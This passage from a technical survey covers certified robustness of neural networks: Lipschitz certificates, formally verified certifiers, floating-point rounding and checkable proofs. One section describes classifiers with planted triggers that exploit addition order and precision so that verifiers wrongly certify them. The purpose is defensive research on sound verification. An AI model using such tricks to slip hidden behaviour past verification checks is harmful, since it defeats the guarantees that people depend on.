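The whole layer has constant 1, even though its two terms have constants 1 and 2. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that networks built from such layers can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 on a closed, bounded set of inputs. The limitation therefore applies to plain stacks of ReLU layers, not to ReLU in general.

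### Training for a global margin

A network with constant 1 can still have tiny margins, and then its certificates are worthless. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, train for large margins by adding one more class, ⊥, which stands for "not certified". Let j be the class with the highest score, and let Lᵢⱼ bound the Lipschitz constant of the margin of j over a rival i. The score of the extra class is

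y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + ε·Lᵢⱼ)

This is the highest score another class could reach if the whole change in the margin were added to that class's score. If yⱼ is still higher, no other class can score higher than j within distance ε, and the network returns j with a certificate. Otherwise it returns ⊥.

At the reference input (1, 0), the two-neuron network gives the first class a score of 2.5 and the second a score of 1. With ε = 0.7 and L = 2, the extra class scores 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4, so the network outputs the first class. If L is instead the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is 4, the extra class scores 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8 and the network outputs the extra class.

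Training can then use ordinary cross-entropy. The extra class is never the correct label, so this loss penalises every image that the network misclassifies or cannot certify. In the example, the loss is 0.76 with L = 2 and 1.59 with L = 4. Because the program computes L from the weights, gradient descent can lower the loss by raising the margin or making the network less steep. Leino and colleagues got better results with a second version of the loss, which weights accuracy and stability separately.

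Training also affects how loose the bound is. For the earlier variant of the two-neuron network that multiplies x1 by a in both neurons, the layer product in the ℓ∞ norm is 2(1 + a), so training against this bound pushes a towards 0, as certified training with intervals does. In the ℓ2 norm, the product is 2 for every a between 0 and 1. This bound is already exact, so training against it does not push the network to remove the cancellation.

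For a given network, local constants can certify more than the global constant because each describes only the ball around one input. But Leino and colleagues proved that for any finite set of inputs a network can certify at radius ε with local constants, some other function gives them all the same classes and certifies them with its global constant. Such a function exists because certified inputs of different classes must be more than 2ε apart, which leaves room for it to rise at a steady rate on both sides of the boundary. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this function, or that the layer product will be close to the function's true constant.

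The extra class also makes a global stability property easy to prove. Suppose a network returns ⊥ unless it can certify a radius of ε/2. If two inputs within ε of each other both receive labels other than ⊥, those labels must match, because the inputs' midpoint lies in both certified balls and would otherwise need two different labels. The proof covers every pair of inputs at once, without the second copy of the network that Katz and colleagues needed. However, the network returns ⊥ near its decision boundaries.

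### Certified accuracy and the choice of norm

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds image classifiers from orthogonal matrices, shifts of the image and an activation that takes the absolute value of some entries. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of two earlier networks. All radii are ℓ2 distances.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
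|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The extra images come from a generative model. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 percentage points, and the much larger LipNeXt, trained on the same kind of data, scored only 1.3 points higher than that. AOL gives up ordinary accuracy for larger margins, so it has the best result at 108/255 among the networks trained without extra images. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 22.4 per cent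 at that radius.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 65.08 per cent that AD-CERT reached on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, because that radius is an ℓ∞ distance, whereas these figures use ℓ2. The two norms can differ by a factor of up to the square root of the number of inputs, about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 extends to an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255. An ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 0.65/255, but it allows a single value to change by 36 brightness levels, while AD-CERT's allows only 2. Ranking the two methods would require testing both with the same norm and radius.

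### A certifier proved correct

A program that computes the certificate can be wrong, even though the certificate is simple enough for a person to check by hand. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found errors in the program that Leino and colleagues had published. One error makes the program underestimate L when a layer has small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those of the next, which left the network's function unchanged. The program then certified 98.42 per cent of test images as correctly classified and stable at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but an attack found counterexamples for 8,682 of those images. A second error makes the program certify any output with equal scores for all classes, at every radius.

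Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what each procedure must guarantee and an automatic prover checks the code against it. Their program works in two stages. The first runs once per network and computes, for every pair of classes, a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the margin:

Lᵢⱼ = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ₋₁‖ · ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖

Here ‖W₁‖ to ‖Wₙ₋₁‖ are upper bounds on the spectral norms of the hidden layers, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the rows of the last weight matrix for classes i and j. The second stage runs for each output and checks that the highest score exceeds every other score by more than ε·Lᵢⱼ.

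Tobler and colleagues proved that if the program returns "certified", every input within ℓ2 distance ε of the original receives the same class. The proof covers the code, including the calculation of L. The code uses exact fractions, so its own arithmetic introduces no uncontrolled rounding. The proof assumes three standard mathematical facts: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two properties of matrix norms.

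A spectral norm has no simple formula, so programs approximate it. The usual method, power iteration, starts with a vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv and measures how much W stretches the result. W can't stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so every estimate is either exact or too low. If L is too low, the certified radius is too large. Power iteration can also miss the largest stretch factor if the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch.

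The Dafny program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and repeats this k times. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries and undoes the squaring by taking k more square roots. That sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, so the result is never below the largest one. With each repetition the largest value dominates more. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the true norm is 2. Starting power iteration at (1, 1) gives:

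| Repetitions | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Tobler and colleagues tested their program on three networks they had trained using the method of Leino and colleagues. Each network had between 1,024 and 1,664 hidden neurons.

| Images | ℓ2 radius | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Time to compute L |
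|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.40 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1 | 79.54 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 35.95 | 19 hours |

The Dafny program's certified accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points below the unverified program's. On the digits, it certified 95.74 per cent of all predictions, including incorrect ones. The share that attacks failed to refute was only 1.72 points higher, so the layer product is close to tight for that network. The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker. At the same radius of 0.141 (36/255), LipNeXt reaches 81.7 per cent, but that network is far larger and is not a plain stack of ReLU layers.

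The program accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which excludes even the two-neuron example because it has a bias of 1.5. The theorem also assumes exact real arithmetic. Deployed networks round their results, and the next section describes certificates that fail for this reason.

### The cost of one certificate

Once L is known, certifying an output takes one run of the network and one comparison per rival class, which would be four comparisons for ACAS Xu. The Dafny program takes about 8 milliseconds per output, including reading and printing, whatever the size of the network, so 10,000 test images take about 80 seconds. The studies described earlier allowed branch and bound between 20 and 1,000 seconds per query.

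The one-off calculation of L was slow mainly because it used exact fractions. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reduced the time for the CIFAR-10 network from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds by using ordinary floating-point numbers and tracking the rounding error. He proved the mathematics correct with a proof assistant, but not the new program's code.

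Murray also compared his certifier with GPUPoly, which runs the DeepPoly relaxation on a graphics processor and does no splitting. His program ran on a laptop processor. The certified accuracies below assume that the network computes in exact arithmetic.

| Images | Lipschitz, ℓ2 radius | Certified (%) | Time (ms) | GPUPoly, ℓ∞ radius | Certified (%) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 2 | 0.0107 | 97.09 | 104 |
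| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 4 | 0.0089 | 49.43 | 231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 6 | 0.0025 | 41.26 | 195 |

Each ℓ∞ ball here lies inside the corresponding ℓ2 ball, so GPUPoly had an easier claim to prove, yet it certified far fewer of the clothing images than the Lipschitz certifier did. But these networks were trained to have a small global Lipschitz constant, which favours the Lipschitz certifier. The result would probably reverse for an ordinarily trained network, because the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too large to certify anything useful.

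When a Lipschitz check fails to certify an input, running it longer doesn't help, because it has no cases to split. It also returns no counterexample, so the input remains undecided. A sensible approach is to run the Lipschitz check first and send only the undecided inputs to a complete verifier.

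## Floating-point arithmetic and checkable proofs

The certificates described so far can be false even when the mathematics behind them is right. They apply to a function on the real numbers, while the deployed network rounds almost every result. The verifier's code may also contain bugs.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks run in float32, a format that stores numbers with 24 significant binary digits. Float64 stores 53 digits and float16 stores 11. In float32, every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 has an exact representation, but the next storable number is 16,777,218. A result between two storable numbers rounds to the nearer one. If it lies exactly halfway, it rounds to the one whose last binary digit is 0. The sum of three numbers can therefore depend on the order in which the computer adds them:

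(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

People who run a network rarely choose the order in which its sums are added. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small units, and the software may divide it differently on another chip or for another batch size.

Rounding can falsify a certificate even for the two-neuron network. Let u = 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, and take the input x1 = 1, x2 = −0.75 + u. It lies just inside the true radius of 0.75, and its exact margin is 2u. In float32, z1 is exactly 0.25 + u, but z2 should be 1.75 − u and rounds to 1.75. Three numbers remain to be added:

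((0.25 + u) − 1.75) + 1.5 = 0

(0.25 + u) + (1.5 − 1.75) = u

With the first order, the two classes tie, so a certificate for ε = 0.75 − u holds for the real-valued network but not for the program. With the second order, the first class still wins.

A slightly smaller radius avoids the problem. The network performs four additions, and for ε below 0.75 every result is smaller than 4 in absolute value, so each addition has a rounding error of at most 2⁻²³. The total error is at most 2⁻²¹, or about 0.0000005, regardless of the order of the additions. At ε = 0.7 the margin is at least 0.1, so the prediction is stable in float32 as well. In float16 the total error could reach 0.004, which reduces the provable radius from 0.75 to about 0.748.

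### False certificates

Jia and Rinard were the first to obtain false certificates from complete verifiers this way. According to Murray, they searched for inputs almost exactly ε away from the decision boundary, much like the input above. Also in 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that a complete verifier missed because of numerical errors in its optimisation solver.

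More precise arithmetic in the verifier would fix the solver's errors, but it would not make the proof apply to the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact real-valued output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can return.

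To show the difference, they planted a trigger in a classifier of handwritten digits. In its hardest version, one neuron adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. Adding these from left to right in float64 gives 512, which is the exact answer. If 2⁵³ comes first, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0. That 0 activates a hidden part of the network, which changes the predicted class. Interval arithmetic from left to right returns only 512, so a verifier that uses this order finds no way to activate the hidden part.

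Szász and colleagues ran the altered classifiers in eight environments, covering every combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). Accuracy was 98.11 per cent with the trigger inactive and 0.11 per cent with it active. They then tested eight verifiers on the networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. In the table, a verifier counts as fooled if it certified any of 100 test images.

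| Trigger | Environments that activated it | Verifiers fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Number format (32 or 64 bits) | all those with the targeted format | 8 of 8 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In PyTorch on a graphics processor, the easiest trigger activated for single images but not for batches of ten. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes against the harder trigger to luck, such as intervals that happened to be wide enough. None of the eight environments activated the hardest trigger, so the last row shows a gap in the verifiers' guarantees, not an observed failure.

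Szász and colleagues also proved that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the deployed program's order of operations, precision and rounding rules. This requires a deployment environment that always uses the same order. If the order can vary, the verifier needs to find one that gives the lowest output, and simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always produce it. They suspect that finding such an order is NP-hard.

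These networks contain enormous weights chosen to deceive. Murray provides better evidence for ordinarily trained networks. He looked for counterexamples to the certificates of the Dafny program from the previous section, whose proof assumes that the network does not round. For each of the program's three networks, he collected 30 false certificates in float32, at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. In float16 the radii ranged from 0.0004 to 0.009, which is not negligible compared with the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3 for these networks. He found some even in float64, at radii of around 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵.

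Murray then searched at the usual radii, starting from real test images and allowing only changes that an ordinary digital image can represent. He found no false certificates for the float32 networks until he altered their weights. He added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the cancellation leaves large errors. The altered network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, and the Dafny program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. An attack refuted 24 of those certificates. Similar changes to the networks for clothing and colour photographs produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

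The danger from rounding error therefore depends on where a network comes from and what precision it runs in. Someone who trains a small network and runs it in float32 can probably rely on a certificate that assumes exact real arithmetic, if the certified lower bound on the margin is well above the rounding error. A network that comes from an untrusted source or runs in float16 needs a proof that accounts for rounding.

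### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

Many verifiers use outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds stay valid despite the verifier's own rounding errors. To cover the deployed network's rounding errors too, the verifier must widen the bounds by the largest error that each of the network's operations could make, and this extra width can grow from layer to layer.

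Murray instead adds the errors to a Lipschitz certificate. A Lipschitz constant alone cannot describe the deployed program, because rounding can make its output jump between two inputs that are almost equal. His method keeps the constant L of the real-valued margin and subtracts two error terms:

m(a) − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Here m(a) is the margin the program computes at the reference input a. E₁ bounds the difference between m(a) and the exact margin at a. The Lipschitz constant limits how far the exact margin can fall within the ball, and E₂ bounds the difference between the exact and computed margins anywhere in the ball. If the result is positive, the program's margin is positive throughout the ball. The certifier also checks that no number can become too large for the floating-point format.

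The error terms start from a standard result. When a computer adds up n products, the error is at most γ times the sum of their absolute values, apart from a tiny allowance for numbers near zero, where

γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

and u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32 or 2⁻¹¹ for float16. This holds for any order of addition. For the 784 inputs of a digit image, γ is about 0.005 per cent in float32 and 47 per cent in float16. Each layer adds its own error and can amplify the errors from earlier layers by up to roughly its spectral norm.

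The table shows the percentage of test images that each method both classified correctly and certified. "Measured" means Murray also ran the network in float64 before deployment and used the results to tighten the error terms. The last two columns are for GPUPoly, which again proves stability in a smaller ball.

| Images | Lipschitz, exact arithmetic | Lipschitz, float32 | Lipschitz, float32, measured | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 |
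|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

The float32 figures for GPUPoly are higher than a sound analysis would give, because Murray left out some of the rounding. With GPUPoly's own float32 setting, certified accuracy on clothing and photographs was 0.02 per cent. Neither method lost any certificates when rounding was accounted for in float64, but both failed to certify anything in float16.

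The CIFAR-10 network lost 27.2 percentage points of its certificates, more because of the task than because of the network's size. Rounding errors grow with the magnitude of the inputs, and CIFAR-10 images have a large norm compared with the small radius to be certified. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points.

With the extra measurements, Murray's check took between 5 and 14 milliseconds per image for the three networks in the table, which have eight to twelve hidden layers of 128 to 512 neurons. It also rejected every false certificate he had found earlier. The machine-checked proof assumes that additions run from left to right, although the underlying result covers any order. It also assumes that every operation rounds in the standard way, but some special hardware and combined operations round differently.

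Mixed-integer programming can also account for rounding. FMIPVerify encloses the floating-point results in intervals of real numbers and encodes the network as a mixed-integer program. According to Murray, its developers tested it on digit and clothing images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of his.

A designer can avoid much of the difficulty by using fixed-point arithmetic, which represents values as whole-number multiples of a fixed step. Additions are then exact in any order unless a number becomes too large, and rounding occurs only at known places. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness. The proof must use the rounded weights, because rounding them produces a different network.

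### Verifying the C code

A more direct approach is to verify the program itself. A network file in ONNX format does not have to specify the order of the arithmetic operations, but C code translated from it does. General software verifiers can then analyse that code using the exact rules of float32 arithmetic.

The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in real arithmetic, but in float32 it can. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger input, 15.0000029. Interval propagation evaluates an increasing activation function only at the two ends of the interval, so its upper bound for SoftSign could be slightly too low.

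In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program. In the table, a false alarm is a reported violation that does not exist, and a false proof is a claim that a false property holds.

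| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only PeSCo's ten errors are failures of soundness, but the many false alarms also make the tools hard to use. Some false alarms arise because C programs call a library for functions such as the exponential, and the verifiers lack an exact description of how the library computes them. When the researchers supplied code for these functions, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes but solved hardly any more problems.

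Verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic can handle only small networks. ESBMC solved all the networks built from logical formulas with five variables, but only four of those with eight variables and none with more. On 296 queries about small controllers from the neural network competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. Those controllers have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons would be near or beyond the limit of current floating-point verifiers. Specialised neural network verifiers routinely handle networks of this size, but only by assuming real arithmetic.

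Manino and colleagues encountered the difference between the two kinds of arithmetic while preparing the benchmark. Neural network verifiers had reported counterexamples for 208 of the original queries, but for two of those queries, none of the counterexamples worked on the C program.

### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier can account for rounding correctly and still report an incorrect proof because of a programming error. Such errors are hard to notice because, when an attack finds no counterexample, the proof may be right or the attack may be too weak. SoundnessBench avoids this ambiguity by including queries with hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that claims to prove one of them must be wrong.

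The neural network competition penalises only the wrong answers that its organisers detect. Unless they know the correct answer in advance, they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. There may therefore have been other wrong answers in 2025 besides those that CORA and SobolBox are known to have given.

Manino and colleagues, who all help develop the verifier ESBMC, ran old versions of it on their new benchmark. The versions from around 2022 and 2023 gave hundreds of wrong answers because of a mistake in one proof technique. Nobody noticed the mistake until an earlier edition of the benchmark appeared, after which the number of wrong answers fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version gave none.

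Proofs on paper can also contain mistakes. Manino and colleagues found one in the original proof that verification is NP-complete. The condition meant to force each input to be 0 or 1 also holds for every value in between. The theorem is still true, and the two neurons per variable described earlier follow their correction.

### A proof that another program can check

A verifier can write out its proof for a much smaller program to check. This is more practical than proving the whole verifier correct, because modern verifiers are large programs that change often. The search for a proof can then use any heuristic, any hardware and even faulty code, because the checker will reject an invalid proof.

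A proof of stability needs two ingredients: a tree of cases, and evidence for each leaf of the tree that the case contains no counterexample. The two-neuron network at ε = 0.7 is small enough to show a complete proof. Let y1 and y2 be the outputs of the two ReLUs. A counterexample would have to satisfy

y1 − y2 + 1.5 ≤ 0

The verifier splits on the sign of z2, as before, so the tree has two leaves.

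If z2 ≤ 0, then y2 = 0. A ReLU output is never negative, so a counterexample would satisfy both of these inequalities:

y1 ≥ 0

−y1 − 1.5 ≥ 0

Adding them gives −1.5 ≥ 0, which is impossible.

If z2 ≥ 0, then y2 = x1 − x2. Since y1 is at least x1 + x2, a counterexample would need 2·x2 + 1.5 ≤ 0. It must also lie in the square, so

−2·x2 − 1.5 ≥ 0

x2 + 0.7 ≥ 0

The first inequality plus twice the second gives −0.1 ≥ 0, which is again impossible.

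The multipliers, 1 and 1 in the first leaf and 1 and 2 in the second, form a Farkas certificate. Farkas' lemma states that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them with non-negative multipliers gives an obvious contradiction of this kind. Multipliers for equations can have either sign. The simplex algorithm can produce the multipliers while it searches, so the verifier doesn't have to look for them separately. Checking a leaf takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding a good tree may take hours.

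A proof can remain valid despite a small error in a multiplier. For example, if rounding in the verifier changes the 2 in the second leaf to 1.99, the combination becomes −0.01·x2 − 0.107 ≥ 0. The left-hand side is at most −0.1 for every x2 between −0.7 and 0.7, so the contradiction remains. If an error were large enough to destroy the contradiction, a checker that uses exact fractions would detect it.

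The files can become very large, because a hard query may have a huge number of leaves. Some leaves are unnecessary. Suppose the verifier had also split the first case, z2 ≤ 0, on the sign of z1. The contradiction there uses only y1 ≥ 0, which holds for either sign of z1, so one leaf can replace the two. Removing splits and inequalities that no contradiction uses shortens a proof without weakening it.

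### A checker with its own proof

The verifier Marabou can produce proofs of this form and includes a C++ checker for them. But that checker also has unproved code and rounds its numbers. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with one that uses exact arithmetic, and they proved the new checker correct. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the code they proved correct is the code that runs.

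The checker starts at the top of the tree and works as follows:

1. At each split on a ReLU, it confirms that this ReLU belongs to the query. It then sets the limits for the two cases, on and off. Marabou can also split the range of any single variable at a chosen value.
2. It repeats this for both branches until it reaches the leaves.
3. At each leaf, it combines the constraints with the given multipliers and confirms that the result is a contradiction.

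Desmartin and colleagues proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution. Their proof uses the easy direction of Farkas' lemma to show that an accepted leaf contains no solution, because a solution would make the combination non-negative and the checker found it to be negative. It also shows that the two branches of every split together cover all the possibilities, so no solution is missed.

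They tested the checker on queries about two networks, one with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and one with 32 that controls a robot. It accepted all 456 proofs, each smaller than 5 MB. On average, Marabou took 5.4 seconds to solve a collision query, the C++ checker took 0.003 seconds to check the proof, and the Imandra checker took 24.6 seconds. The averages for the robot controller were 5.6, 0.03 and 26.7 seconds.

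Checking with Imandra therefore takes more than four times as long as finding the proof, whereas a separate checker is usually attractive partly because it is faster. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this to exact arithmetic and simple data structures, such as lists that the program has to step through to reach each entry. Better data structures could make it faster. They also had to switch off some of Marabou's optimisations, because the checker does not cover limits that Marabou derives from the ReLU rules. Those optimisations may be essential on harder queries.

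The theorem applies to the query, expressed as a set of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. A user still has to trust Imandra and the code that translates the network and the property into that form. The query models the network in exact arithmetic, so a checked proof does not address rounding in the deployed program.

Checkable proofs become more valuable as AI systems write more of the code. If a verifier such as Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI assistant, produced proofs, nobody would need to trust the code that found them. Murray used AI assistants for much of his machine-checked proof and for his certifier. The proof assistant Rocq checks the reasoning, but not whether the definitions and theorems describe the intended network, so Murray reviewed those and the assumptions himself.

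### One definition for running and proving

Marabou's proofs suit verifiers that solve linear programs. α,β-CROWN and similar tools instead derive linear bounds, so a checker for them has to recompute those bounds. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can recompute them, written in the proof assistant and programming language Lean.

TorchLean is also meant to close a gap between the network that runs and the one that the verifier analyzes. Usually these are separate versions, and export software converts one into the other. If the export handles the edges of an image differently, for example, a valid certificate may describe a different function from the one that runs. TorchLean represents a network as a single graph of operations with a precise mathematical meaning. It uses this graph to run the network, train it and compute bounds, and can interpret the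 graph with real numbers, float32 numbers or intervals.

TorchLean's *Verification* guide divides claims into three groups. "Proved" means that Lean has a theorem, "checked" means that Lean has recomputed or validated an imported result, and "assumed" means that the user has to trust something outside Lean. For a result from α,β-CROWN, the work divides as follows:

- The external program searches for good slopes α and decides which neurons to split. Lean does not need to know how it found them.
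- Lean recomputes the linear bounds, neuron by neuron, from the given slopes. If the file lists a neuron as on, Lean confirms that its lower limit is at least 0. If the file lists it as off, the upper limit must be at most 0.
- For the operations that its soundness theorems cover, bounds that pass these checks enclose the network's output.

The branching search is not formally verified, so a proof for the whole ball also needs evidence that the checked cases cover the ball. The Imandra theorem includes this evidence. The developers test the code for graphics processors but have not proved it correct.

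One of TorchLean's demonstrations uses a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(0.1·x1 + 0.2·x2 + 0.1)

h2 = ReLU(0.3·x1 + 0.4·x2 + 0.2)

h3 = ReLU(0.5·x1 + 0.6·x2 + 0.3)

f = 0.7·h1 + 0.8·h2 + 0.9·h3 + 0.4

The reference input is (0.5, 0.8) and ε = 0.1, so x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.7 and 0.9. Interval propagation gives 0.28 to 0.34 for h1, 0.60 to 0.74 for h2 and 0.92 to 1.14 for h3. It follows that

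1.904 ≤ f ≤ 2.256

for every input in the square. All the weights are positive, so the lowest inputs give the lowest output and the highest inputs give the highest. The interval is therefore exact.

In exact arithmetic, Lean can check every part of this claim: the network's definition, the calculation of the limits, and the theorem that interval propagation encloses the output. The same claim about a float32 program needs another step, because the program rounds both its weights and its results. For example, 0.1 has no exact binary form, so float32 stores it as about 0.1000000015. TorchLean can extend a theorem about real numbers to float32 by adding an error allowance, as long as every value in the calculation stays finite. A small allowance is enough here, but the limits 1.904 and 2.256 would have to move outwards slightly because the exact network reaches both.
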